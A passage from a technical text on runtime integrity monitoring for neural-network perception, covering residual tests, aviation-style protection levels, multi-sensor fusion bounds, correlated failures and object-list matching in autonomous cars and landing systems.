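A network's errors also differ from ordinary sensor noise. Classical methods usually assume Gaussian noise, in which large errors are extremely rare. With a standard deviation of 1 m, an error of more than 6 m would occur about twice in a billion readings. But a camera channel that fits the template of the wrong class can misjudge the distance by several metres. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues treat Gaussian noise as the normal case and count anything else, such as a misidentified corner, as a fault. This keeps the formulas usable, but any statistical threshold or error bound then depends on how often such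 faults occur. Historical records exist for estimating that rate in satellite navigation, but not for the runway network.

Object lists add another difficulty because software has to match the objects before it can subtract their positions. Suppose the camera reports pedestrians at 40 and 44 m, and the lidar reports them at 40.2 and 44.1 m. The correct pairs give differences of 0.2 and 0.1 m, while the wrong pairs give about 4 m each, even though both channels are nearly right. If one list lacks a pedestrian, the software can't compute a difference for that pedestrian.

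In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty in a simulated factory. Workers wear radio tags, and a camera network locates them independently. The software uses each worker's unique ID to pair the tag position with the camera position. The residual is the distance between the two positions, and the check passes only if it has stayed within 5 cm for the last half second. If the check fails, the controller assumes that the worker has moved at the highest possible speed from the last position on which both systems agreed, and stops any robot the worker could have reached.

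Even with the right pairs, the software has to estimate both positions for the same moment before subtracting them. The tags report every 0.02 s and the cameras every 0.2 s, and a worker walking at 1.5 m/s moves 30 cm between two camera images, six times the permitted difference. The simulation is also easier than a real factory. It produces tag positions by adding Gaussian noise to the true ones, so the tags never fail for the same reason as the cameras. In a real factory, a metal shelf could hide a worker from the camera and also disturb the radio signal.

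## Bounding undetected error with protection levels

A small residual shows that the measurements agree with each other, but the estimate can still be wrong because part of any fault shifts the estimate instead of adding to the residual. The residual alone does not show how large this error is. Aircraft that navigate by satellite therefore compute a protection level, a bound on the estimation error that holds with a stated probability even if a fault has gone undetected.

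### How an aircraft decides whether to trust its position

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to every satellite in view. It needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error. A fifth lets it check whether all the distances fit a single position, and a sixth usually lets it work out which satellite is wrong and exclude it. Engineers call these checks receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). They use the same kind of residual as the check on the three range readings of the pedestrian.

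Classic RAIM generally allows for one faulty satellite at a time. Advanced RAIM combines several satellite systems, such as GPS and Galileo, and allows for several simultaneous faults, each with its own prior probability. It computes one position using all the satellites and additional positions that each leave out a suspect group. If leaving out a group moves the position further than expected from noise alone, the receiver raises an alarm.

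Ground stations can do part of the checking. In EGNOS, a European service, they monitor the GPS satellites and send corrections and error bounds to aircraft through geostationary satellites. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the requirements for each type of approach. One type, LPV-200, guides pilots by satellite down to a decision height of 200 feet (61 m). Its main requirements are:

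- The alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, is 40 m horizontally and 35 m vertically.
- The integrity risk, the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a timely warning, may be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in 5 million.
- The time to alert, the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the warning, is 6 s.

The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. The FAA's *WAAS PAN Report 81* (2022) applies the same rule to the American counterpart of EGNOS: LPV-200 is available when the horizontal protection level is below 40 m and the vertical one below 35 m. With a vertical alert limit of 35 m, the comparison can turn out in several ways:

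| Protection level | True error | Receiver's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5 m | Use the position | Safe |
| 45 m | 5 m | Do not use it | Safe, but the service is unavailable |
| 20 m | 28 m | Use the position | Misleading information |
| 20 m | 38 m | Use the position | Hazardous misleading information |

*Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity*, in the magazine Coordinates, explains the difference between the last two rows. In both, the error exceeds the protection level, so the bound has failed. The information is hazardous only in the last row, where the error also exceeds the alert limit while the receiver still indicates the position is safe to use.

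The outcome in the second row results from caution. During a geomagnetic storm on 21 October 2023, signal errors became harder to correct, protection levels rose, and parts of Europe lost the service for a time. The European Union reports no case in which such disturbances led to a dangerous error without a warning. An aircraft that loses the service can abandon the approach or switch to other instruments. The car in the running example has fewer options. It is 2.7 s from reaching the pedestrian, so a warning that may take 6 s would be useless.

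### Testing the residual

Before RAIM computes a protection level, it tests whether the residual is larger than noise can explain. If the software has scaled each measurement by its noise and there is no fault, the squared length of the residual follows a chi-square distribution:

‖r‖² ~ χ² with n − m degrees of freedom

where n is the number of measurements and m the number of unknowns. This is the distribution of a sum of n − m squared, independent standard normal values. Engineers choose an acceptable false-alarm probability and set a threshold τ that ‖r‖ exceeds only that often when nothing is wrong.

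Four runway corners give 8 pixel coordinates for 6 unknowns, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom, so the probability that ‖r‖² exceeds τ² is exp(−τ²/2). For a false-alarm probability of 0.001, τ² is 13.8 and τ is 3.72.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to a neural network that finds runway corners. For each coordinate, the network outputs a position and a standard deviation, and the test depends on both. It raises alarms over harmless errors if the standard deviations are too small, and misses real faults if they are too large.

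They trained their networks on 10,093 images from LARD, a public dataset of runway images, and validated them on 1,261. The network used for the fault tests was off by 0.8 pixels on average. Its standard deviations were close to the actual errors but slightly too small, and the authors suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. On the validation images, the squared residuals closely followed the theoretical chi-square curve, which supports the Gaussian noise model for images similar to the training data.

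They also tested a common failure, in which the network mistakes some other feature for the far end of the runway. In one image, it placed the far end 184 m too close to the aircraft. No aircraft position could make a runway of the known length appear that way, so the residual was large. To test this more generally, they shifted the far end by 184 m in all the validation examples. The resulting residuals were clearly separate from the normal ones.

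The shifted examples are artificial, though. They show that the test can catch this mistake, but not how often the network makes it or which other mistakes it makes. Valentin and colleagues also point out that detection gets worse as the corners' errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual.

### From a passed test to a protection level

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues add the missing bound by calculating how far a fault could move the estimate and still have a realistic chance of passing the test. The calculation has five steps.

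**List the possible faults.** If any fault were possible, the bound would be infinite, because some faults leave no residual. The method therefore works with fault hypotheses, each of which names the corners that are wrong. The named corners may be wrong by any amount in any direction, but the remaining ones must be enough to determine the unknowns. Since each corner gives two coordinates, the largest number of faulty corners is

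number of corners − m/2

Four corners and six unknowns give 4 − 3 = 1, so the method can consider only one faulty corner at a time.

**Assign probabilities.** If each corner is faulty with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that one particular set of s corners out of N is faulty and the rest are not is

P(H) = pˢ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ˢ

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use p = 10⁻⁴, so the probability that exactly one of the four corners is faulty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴.

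They set the total integrity risk at 10⁻⁵ and allocate half to ordinary noise and half to faults. The probability that a fault causes an excessive error without an alarm must therefore be at most 5 × 10⁻⁶. Since the probability that a fault is present is 4 × 10⁻⁴, the test can miss at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ / 4 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.0125 of the faults that occur, or one in 80.

**Find the worst-case slope.** The slope g is the error a fault causes in the estimate, divided by the length of the residual it leaves:

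g = |eᵀH†f| / ‖(I − HH†)f‖

where f is the fault, H and H† are as in the residual formula, and e picks out one unknown, such as the distance to the runway. In the earlier example, a radar reading that was 6 m too long moved the average by 2 m and left a residual of (−2, −2, 4), whose length is 4.9 m. The slope was therefore 2 / 4.9 = 0.41. A steeper slope means a larger error for the same residual.

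For a given set of faulty corners, the steepest slope has a closed formula, so the software doesn't have to search through possible faults:

g² = eᵀH†A (Aᵀ(I − HH†)A)⁻¹ AᵀH†ᵀe

where A selects the coordinates of the faulty corners. The software computes this for every hypothesis and keeps the largest value.

**Find the largest fault that may pass.** A fault adds a fixed amount to the residual, and noise can then make the residual longer or shorter. The length of the fixed part is λ, the non-centrality. The software looks for the λ at which noise brings the residual back below the threshold exactly as often as the budget permits:

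P(‖r‖ < τ, given λ) = 0.0125

With 2 degrees of freedom and τ = 3.72, λ is 5.85. It is larger than τ because even a fault of this size occasionally passes.

**Add the two parts.** The protection level is

PL = g·λ + k·σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the estimate due to noise, and k is the number of standard deviations that cover the noise half of the budget, here 4.56. A fault with a smaller λ may pass often, but it moves the estimate by less than g·λ. A fault with a larger λ may move the estimate further, but the test misses it less than one time in 80.

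### A runway with four corners

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues simulate a runway 50 m wide and 3 km long, viewed by a camera 1 km from the near end at a height of 150 m. In the image, the near end is 368 pixels wide and the far end is 92 pixels wide. Each pixel coordinate has noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel.

The solver works out the distance almost entirely from the width of the near end. If the network places one near corner a pixel too far to the side, the estimated distance changes by about 2.7 m. The rest of the image fits the new distance almost as well, because moving the aircraft by 2.7 m would change the width of the far end by only 0.06 pixels, and small adjustments to height and pitch can offset the vertical shifts. The residual therefore has a length of only 0.044, which gives a slope of about 61 m per unit of residual.

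Noise alone gives the distance a standard deviation of 3.82 m. With the false-alarm probability of 0.001 from above, the protection level is

PL = 61.1 × 5.85 + 4.56 × 3.82 ≈ 375 m

The protection level of 374 m is far above the horizontal alert limit of 40 m, so the aircraft must not use the position. A bound for noise alone would have been 17 m, so the aircraft would have accepted the same estimate. The other 357 m allow for a single near corner being about 133 pixels out of place.

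An error of this size along the runway also affects height, because a descending aircraft's target height depends on its estimated distance from the runway. On the usual 3° descent, 375 m of distance corresponds to about 20 m of height.

If another instrument supplies the orientation, only three unknowns remain. A change in pitch can then no longer hide an error in a corner, and the result is very different:

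| | Orientation unknown | Orientation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 2 | 5 |
| Threshold τ | 3.72 | 4.53 |
| Non-centrality λ | 5.85 | 6.40 |
| Worst-case slope g | 61.1 m | 2.40 m |
| Standard deviation σ | 3.82 m | 2.60 m |
| Protection level | 375 m | 27 m |
| Decision at an alert limit of 40 m | Do not use | Use |

The standard deviation falls by only a third, but the slope falls by a factor of 25. So adding information that exposes faults can matter much more than making the estimate slightly more precise.

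The 27 m figure assumes that the supplied orientation is exact. A pitch error of 0.1° would shift all four corners by about 13 pixels, and none of the fault hypotheses includes such a shift. The budget is also larger than the 2 × 10⁻⁷ that aviation allows for a whole approach. With that smaller budget, the protection levels for this single image rise to about 460 m and 33 m. The formula also treats the relation between pixels and position as linear, which is a rough approximation when a corner is 133 pixels out of place on a runway end 368 pixels wide.

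### How distance and extra corners change the bound

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues use a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ instead of 0.001 in their own calculation. Allowing fewer false alarms raises the threshold to 4.80, so larger faults can pass and the bound is looser. Their protection level along the runway is over 400 m.

They also varied the distance, with the aircraft on a 3° descent. At 2 km from the runway, the protection level exceeded 700 m along the runway, while the levels sideways and in height were between 24 and 52 m. The bound on pitch stayed below 0.5°, but the bounds on roll and yaw were above 4°.

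With the orientation supplied, the protection level along the runway at 2 km fell below 140 m, and the lateral and vertical levels fell to about 2.5 m and 6 m. The vertical level would now meet the 35 m limit for LPV-200, but the level along the runway would still exceed the 40 m limit.

More points on the runway also help. With the aircraft at 1 km and the orientation unknown, the bound along the runway falls from over 400 m with four points to about 32 m with 20 and below 26 m with 30. The extra points lie along the edges of the runway. A theoretical analysis gives the approximate rates for N points:

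- The noise part falls as N^(−1/2), because averaging over more points reduces noise.
- The fault part falls as N^(−3/4). The slope falls as 1/N, but with more points the noise in the residual grows too, so the largest fault that may pass grows as N^(1/4).
- Both parts are proportional to the pixel noise, so halving the noise halves the protection level.

With five or more points, the method can also cover two simultaneous faults. This loosens the bound, but by less as the number of points grows.

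All these results come from simulated points with Gaussian noise. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have not yet tested the protection levels on real runway images, so it is still unknown how often a real error would exceed them.

### An earlier protection level on real flights

Li and Waslander (2019), in *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization*, tested a simpler kind of protection level on recorded flights. They adapted RAIM to a drone that finds its position by matching features in camera images to a map. Two satellites rarely fail at the same time, but often more than 10% of the feature matches are wrong. Their method therefore repeatedly removes the feature that contributes most to the residual until the rest pass the chi-square test. It then assumes that at most one wrong feature remains.

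Their protection level also adds a fault part to a noise part, but it uses no fault probabilities and no integrity budget. They set the false-alarm probability to 0.05 and k to 3, both typical values in robotics. The fault part covers the worst single feature whose contribution to the squared residual equals the threshold. The result is a plausible upper limit on the error, but the calculation does not determine how often the error may exceed it.

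They compared the protection level with the usual bound of three standard deviations on five recorded flights through a machine hall, where a laser tracker had measured the drone's true position. If the errors were Gaussian with the assumed noise, three standard deviations would cover 99.7% of them. With the software's default noise setting, that bound covered the error in one horizontal direction in only 22% to 54% of frames, depending on the flight. The protection level covered about 85% on one flight and about 95% on the others. With larger assumed noise, those figures rose to about 95% and nearly 100%.

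The protection level was much better than the usual bound, but with the default setting it still failed in about one frame in 20 on most flights. An aviation requirement allows one dangerous failure in 5 million approaches. Li and Waslander suspected that map errors caused the result on the worst flight, and the error fell from 3.2 to 1.1 cm when they removed the map errors from the comparison. A wrong map can affect many features at once, and a bound for one wrong feature does not cover that case.

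### Can the method carry over to neural networks?

The protection level formula works for any measurements with a known H, including the outputs of a neural network. The probability attached to it is harder to justify, because it depends on how the network fails.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues had no fault records for the runway network, so they had to assume a fault probability p of 10⁻⁴ per corner, and they leave its calibration to future work. With four corners, the method cannot cover two simultaneous faults, so the probability of such double faults has to fit within the risk budget of 10⁻⁵. If faults are independent, that probability is about 6p², which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for p = 10⁻⁴. But if the network misplaces each corner more often than about once in 800 images, double faults alone exceed the budget, and no protection level exists, however good the image.

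The assumption that faults are independent is at least as important. Suppose p is really 10⁻⁴, but one corner fault in ten also affects a second corner. The probability of a double fault is then about 4 × 10⁻⁵, four times the budget. Glare or a shadow could cause such a fault by hiding a whole end of the runway.

When the network placed the far end 184 m too close, it got both far corners wrong. This is a double fault, which the four-corner protection level does not cover. Valentin and colleagues detected it easily in their images, but that result depends on the geometry. For the simulated runway seen from 1 km, the same mistake would widen the far end by only 4.4 pixels and leave a residual of about 3.1, below the detection threshold of 3.72. The rest of the mistake would mainly become a height error of about 2.5 m in the solver's estimate, which is harmless, but another double fault might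 cause a harmful error.

Additional points, such as the markings at the start of the runway, would let the method cover double faults, but it would still be necessary to know how often several points fail together. The network's standard deviations also need to be checked. If they are 20% too small, the protection level is also 20% too small, and the 27 m in the example should be 34 m.

For a car, the method can bound the distance to a pedestrian who is on the object list. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar channels each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 m, and the fault probability and budgets are the same as for the runway. The fault part is then 0.35 m and the noise part 0.40 m, so the protection level is 0.75 m. The planner in the running example may use the distance because this is below its alert limit, the 1 m it keeps in reserve. But if a shared computer delays all three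 channels by 0.4 s, the distance is wrong by 6 m, while the residual remains zero and the protection level 0.75 m.

A missed pedestrian has no estimated distance, so the method has no error to bound. For the aircraft, the runway's existence and its four corners are known in advance, and only the aircraft's position is uncertain. The car has no such prior information about the pedestrians on the road.

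## Inferring an error bound from agreement between sensors

Calculating a protection level requires knowing how often each measurement is faulty, and nobody has such records for most neural networks. Agreement between channels gives a simpler error bound, which relies on an assumption about how many channels can be wrong at once instead of on fault probabilities.

### Two channels

Suppose the camera channel puts the pedestrian at distance a, the lidar channel puts the same pedestrian at b, and the true distance is x. The bound has two conditions:

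- The channels agree to within d, so |a − b| ≤ d.
- At least one channel is within e of the truth.

If the lidar is the accurate one, then |b − x| ≤ e, and the camera's error is

|a − x| ≤ |a − b| + |b − x| ≤ d + e

If two channels differ by at most d, and at least one of them is within e of the truth, then both are within e + d of the truth. We don't need to know which one is the accurate one. The car can check the first condition in every frame, but it cannot check the second, so the designer has to justify it in advance.

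The planner in the running example tolerates an error of 1 m. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) uses the same figure as a benchmark, because an error of about 1 m can put a road user in the wrong lane. If e is 0.5 m, d can be at most 0.5 m.

That threshold is tight for ordinary sensors. If each channel has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 m. It exceeds 0.5 m in 7.7% of comparisons, although nothing is wrong. A wider threshold helps, but it also loosens the bound:

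| Threshold d | Bound e + d | False alarms | Average time between them at ten comparisons a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 29% | 0.3 s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m | 7.7% | 1.3 s |
| 0.7 m | 1.2 m | 1.3% | 7.5 s |
| 1.0 m | 1.5 m | 0.04% | 4 min |

Reducing the noise to 0.1 m in each channel would cut false alarms at the 0.5 m threshold to 0.04% of comparisons. The planner can also use the average of the two readings, which is within e + d/2 of the truth. It can then set d to 1 m and still have an error bound of 1 m.

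For stopping in time, the planner can do better by using the nearer of the two distances. Only an overestimate is dangerous here, and the nearer reading can't be larger than the accurate one, so it overestimates the true distance by at most e, however much the channels disagree. However, the planner will brake unnecessarily when the nearer reading is the wrong one.

All of these bounds fail if both channels are wrong. In the earlier example of the shared computer delay, the channels agree perfectly, and the calculation gives a bound of 1 m when the actual error is 6 m.

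### Three or more channels

With more channels, a designer can allow some of them to be wrong by any amount. In the standard method, named after Keith Marzullo, each of n channels reports an interval that should contain the true value. The designer chooses f, the largest number of intervals that may be wrong. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) defines the fused result as the smallest interval that contains every intersection of n − f of the intervals. If at most f channels are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so their intersection contains it too, and so does the fused result.

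Here is the method with three channels and f = 1. The pedestrian is at 40 m in every row.

| Camera (m) | Lidar (m) | Radar (m) | Fused result (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.5–42.5 | 39.3–40.3 | 39.6–40.6 | 39.5–40.6 |
| 39.5–42.5 | 39.3–40.3 | 45.5–46.5 | 39.5–40.3 |
| 39.5–42.5 | 39.3–40.3 | 41.5–42.5 | 39.5–42.5 |
| 39.5–42.5 | 45.3–46.3 | 45.5–46.5 | 45.5–46.3 (wrong) |

When the radar is wrong by 6 m, its interval overlaps neither of the others and doesn't affect the result. An error of 2 m does more harm because the radar interval then overlaps the camera's. The method has two overlapping pairs and can't choose between them, so the result has to cover both and grows to 3 m.

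The fused interval can't grow without limit, though. Each of its ends lies in at least n − f of the original intervals, and any two groups of n − f intervals share at least n − 2f members. If n is greater than 2f, at least one original interval therefore contains both ends, and the fused interval is no wider than that one. But that interval could be a faulty one that is far too wide. To guarantee that a correct interval contains both ends, n must be greater than 3f. Three sensors are therefore enough to tolerate one fault, but four are needed to guarantee that the result is no wider than some correct interval. In simulations with ten sensors, *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) found that Marzullo's method performed well when no more than a third were faulty.

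Marzullo's method uses intervals, so it requires knowing how accurate each sensor is. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses a single reading from each sensor instead. For N sensors of which up to q are corrupted, it takes every group of N − q sensors and measures how far the members lie from the group's average. The estimate comes from the tightest group. With readings of 40.2, 39.8 and 46 m and q = 1, the tightest pair is the first two, which average 40 m.

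The argument is the same as for two channels. Suppose sound sensors err by at most ν. In a group of only sound sensors, every member is within 2ν of the group's average, so the same is true of the tightest group. If N is greater than 2q, the tightest group includes at least one sound sensor, which is within ν of the truth, so the group's average is wrong by at most 3ν. The software can pick the group without knowing ν, but stating the bound in metres requires it.

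Both methods also apply when an attacker has taken over some of the sensors, a case that Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016) consider in *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*. A clever attacker would choose an error like the 2 m one, which still overlaps a correct interval, over the 6 m one. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee add earlier measurements to the fusion, which never makes the result less precise and can make it much more precise. They tested this in simulation and on a ground robot. Park, Ivanov and colleagues also allow for sensors that are wrong only briefly, and they detect attacks from pairs of inconsistent measurements.

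In all of this work, the designer assumes the number of faults, f, and the car never observes it. The data can sometimes show that f is too small, because if no distance lies in at least n − f intervals, more than f of them must be wrong. But they can't show that f is large enough. For example, a single faulty camera could produce exactly the same data as the last row of the table.

### Why channels fail together

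Choosing f = 1 means assuming that two channels practically never fail in the same frame. The usual argument for this multiplies their failure rates. If the camera and lidar channels each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, they should both miss the same pedestrian once in a million times (0.001 × 0.001).

This is correct only if the misses are independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give the general formula for two channels with the same small failure rate p:

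P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. A correlation of 0.1 sounds small. It means that when one channel misses the pedestrian, the other also does so about one time in ten. With p = 0.001, both channels then miss the pedestrian about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often as the multiplication suggests. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the joint rate.

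Ordinary weather could produce such a correlation. If one frame in 100 is foggy, each channel misses 10% of pedestrians in fog, and neither misses any in clear air, then each channel's overall miss rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. Even if the two channels fail independently within the fog, they both miss the pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all frames, or one in 10,000. All of these joint misses happen in fog, where the joint miss rate is one in 100.

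Fog causes common-cause failures, in which one condition makes several sensors wrong at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by origin, and several origins appear under more than one sensor. Fog, rain and snow reduce contrast for the camera and scatter the lidar's pulses. Dirt can cover the camera lens, the lidar window and the radar's housing. Temperature changes can shift the calibration of both lidar and radar. The sensors also differ in useful ways. For example, radar works well in fog and darkness, but reflections from metal surfaces can give it ghost targets that a camera wouldn't see.

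Programs can share weaknesses that have nothing to do with hardware. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, presumably because some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle correctly.

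Gottschalk and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to classify images of handwritten letters, or small colour photos of animals and vehicles, and measured how strongly the errors within each pair were correlated. They averaged the results over ten runs:

| What differed between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, photos |
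|---|---|---|
| Only the random starting values | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Architecture, training images and method of setting the starting values | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture made no real difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation somewhat, but it stayed far above 0.1. Penalising networks during training for repeating each other's mistakes brought the correlation for letters below 0.3 at the strongest setting. But average accuracy also dropped from over 91% to about 72%, so the lower correlation was not much use.

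Giving the networks different inputs worked better. When five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation fell to about 0.24. The individual networks were right 70% to 82% of the time. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

These are toy problems with very high error rates, and five views of a digit have more in common than a camera image and a radar echo, so the correlation between real sensors could well be lower than 0.24. But a designer who relies on multiplying error rates needs it to be hundreds of times lower, and the experiment gives no reason to assume that it is.

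### The industrial case for separate channels

Independence would make safety much cheaper for car makers to prove, as Weast (2020) argues in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, a position paper for Intel. He objects to the usual design, in which camera, lidar and radar data all feed a single description of the scene, because that description may no longer be good enough if mud covers the lens or metal plates on the road interfere with the radar. He proposes two complete subsystems, one that can drive with cameras alone and one that can drive with radar and lidar alone.

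Weast wants at least 10⁷ hours of driving between sensing failures that could cause a crash. He estimates that human drivers have one injury accident in about 50,000 hours. Proving the 10⁷ figure directly would take that many hours of driving without an incident. But if each of two subsystems fails only once in 10⁴ hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10⁸ hours. A test fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate the 10⁴-hour figure for each subsystem within a few months.

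With a correlation of 0.1, the same two subsystems would fail together about once in 10⁵ hours, which is ten times better than one subsystem alone but misses the target by a factor of 100. Reaching 10⁷ hours requires that no more than one in 1,000 camera failures coincide with a failure of the other subsystem. Fog alone makes this doubtful, since it affects both the cameras and the lidar. The subsystems may also share a clock, a power supply or a map. And if the same team labelled the training data for both and never marked people lying on the road, the two sets of networks could both fail to detect them.

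Developers could try to measure the correlation, but joint failures are so rare that this takes nearly as much data as testing the two channels together. Suppose they want to show that two channels both miss the pedestrian at most once in a million frames. Testing the pair directly takes about 3 million labelled frames without a joint miss, at 95% confidence. Showing that each channel alone misses at most one in 1,000 takes only a few thousand frames. But developers also have to show that the correlation is below about 0.001, which takes about 3 million frames by the formula of Gottschalk and colleagues, even if the true correlation is zero.

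The multiplication covers only cases in which both subsystems fail, so it is valid only if the car brakes whenever either one reports a pedestrian, even when the report is false. Weast considers the extra braking mainly a comfort issue, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance.

Separate channels are still worth having because their outputs can be checked for agreement, whereas a system that merges all the raw data at the start produces only one output. But the factor of 10,000 is overstated, and it comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

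### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

So far, each channel's error rate has come from labelled tests. With three channels, we can sometimes estimate these rates from unlabelled driving data, using only how often the channels agree.

Let each channel answer yes or no to whether a pedestrian is in the lane, and let its answer be wrong with probability p. Two channels A and B agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share of frames in which they agree, S, satisfies

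2S(A,B) − 1 = (1 − 2p(A)) (1 − 2p(B))

Suppose camera and lidar agree in 93.2% of frames, camera and radar in 86.0%, and lidar and radar in 88.4%. The left-hand sides are then 0.864, 0.72 and 0.768. Multiplying the two that involve the camera and dividing by the third cancels lidar and radar:

(1 − 2p(camera))² = 0.864 × 0.72 / 0.768 = 0.81

so 1 − 2p is 0.9, and the camera is wrong in 5% of frames. The same steps give 2% for the lidar and 10% for the radar, without a single label.

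The agreement rate between two channels is not enough to determine the error rate of each. The 93.2% agreement between camera and lidar fits error rates of 5% and 2%, but it also fits a perfect lidar and a camera that is wrong in 6.8% of frames.

Steinhardt and Liang prove a much more general version in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (2016). Their version covers any number of classes and lets a channel's errors depend on the true class. For example, a detector may miss pedestrians more often than it reports ones that aren't there. The three channels must be conditionally independent, which means that once you know the true class, knowing one channel's output doesn't help you predict another's. The new data need not resemble the training data, which makes the method attractive for a car.

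They tested the method on handwritten digits that became darker towards the edges, a distortion the network had not seen in training. The estimated error stayed close to the true error as the distortion grew. However, they had built each image from the pixels of three different pictures of the same digit, so the three parts were independent by construction. They call the assumption of independence the most restrictive part of the method.

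Another limit is that agreement rates stay the same if every answer is reversed, so error rates of 95%, 98% and 90% would fit the example equally well. The method therefore needs separate evidence that the channels are mostly right. It also needs a lot of data for rare classes, such as a pedestrian in the lane, because most frames don't contain one.

Correlated errors do the most damage, because nothing in the result gives them away. Take the three channels above and add fog in 2% of frames, which makes camera and lidar wrong together and leaves the radar unaffected:

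| Channel | True error rate with fog | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Lidar | 4.0% | 1.9% |
| Radar | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The estimates for camera and lidar are about the same as without fog, so the method misses the common-cause failure. It also raises the estimated error rate of the radar, the only channel that the fog did not affect.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, applied this kind of estimate to real cars. Many cars with lane keeping assist show the driver whether the system currently detects the lane markings. To estimate how often this display is right, they combined it with two other signals, the confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen and whether the driver steered strongly within the next three seconds. The final sample covered 37,353 seconds of difficult driving in 13 models from three manufacturers.

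They estimated that the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of those seconds. The cars' displays reported the lane as not detected in only 47% of these hard seconds, while the separate camera's confidence was low in 80%. Honda's display did much better than average, at 79%.

Both systems look at the same road through a camera, so a scene that is hard for one may be hard for the other. The strength of this correlation can't be estimated from only three signals, so Yang and colleagues repeated the estimate with the correlation fixed at 25%, 50% and 100% of its maximum. The 47% estimate fell to between 39% and 45%, and Honda's fell to 58% in the worst case. They conclude that the display is, if anything, less complete than their main estimate suggests.

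That holds for a correlation between the display and the separate camera, but hard steering may also be correlated with low confidence in the separate camera. Drivers steer hard mostly because the road bends, as Yang and colleagues found, and the separate camera's confidence was also low more often in sharper bends. A bend could therefore trigger both signals even where the car perceives the markings well. The display, as the third signal, would then look worse than it is, as with the radar in the fog, so the true figure could also be higher than 47%.

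## Matching object lists to find phantom and missed objects

Before the software can compare two object lists, it has to work out which entries refer to the same object. An entry with no match may be a phantom, or the other channel may have missed a real object.

### Pairing the entries

The software first converts both lists to the same moment and the same coordinates. A car at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m in 0.1 s, so if the lidar list is 0.1 s newer than the camera list, a pedestrian at 40 m in the camera list is at 38.5 m in the lidar list. The software knows the car's speed and can subtract this movement, but for an oncoming car it also has to allow for the other car's speed. To convert the coordinates, it uses the calibration, which records where each sensor sits and which way it points. If the camera points 1° away from its recorded direction, a pedestrian at 40 m appears 0.7 m too far to one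 side.

The second step is to compare only the region that both sensors can see. The racing car in *HALO* (2025), for example, has a radar that can detect obstacles too distant to appear in the lidar data. Without this limit, the check would count every such obstacle as a disagreement. It would do the same for an obstacle that a parked van hides from only one of the sensors.

The third step is to pair the entries. Suppose the camera reports pedestrians at 40.0 and 41.2 m, the lidar reports them at 40.7 and 42.0 m, and the software accepts pairs up to 1 m apart, a limit called the gate. If the software starts with the closest pair, it joins 41.2 to 40.7 m. The remaining entries are 2 m apart, so they stay unpaired. An assignment method instead looks for the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. It joins 40.0 to 40.7 m and 41.2 to 42.0 m, which leaves no entry unpaired. The Hungarian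 algorithm, a standard assignment method, finds this pairing without trying every combination.

In the last step, the software interprets the entries that are still unpaired. It should wait until this step to decide how to treat entries near or beyond the edge of the shared region. If the region ends at 40 m and the software discards everything beyond it before pairing, a pedestrian whom the camera places at 39.9 m and the lidar at 40.1 m stays only on the camera's list, with no lidar entry to pair with.

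Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, tested a similar check on a 1:8 scale model car with a stereo camera and a lidar camera. Their software calculates a region of interest from the car's speed and steering angle and ignores objects outside it. It then compares class, distance, width and height, and an entry that has found no partner by a time limit counts as inconsistent. They set up three scenes in which nothing moved:

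- A wooden pedestrian stood outside the region, and only the lidar camera detected it. The check passed.
- The same pedestrian stood inside the region, and again only the lidar camera detected it. The check failed.
- A traffic light stood inside the region, and both sensors detected it. The check passed.

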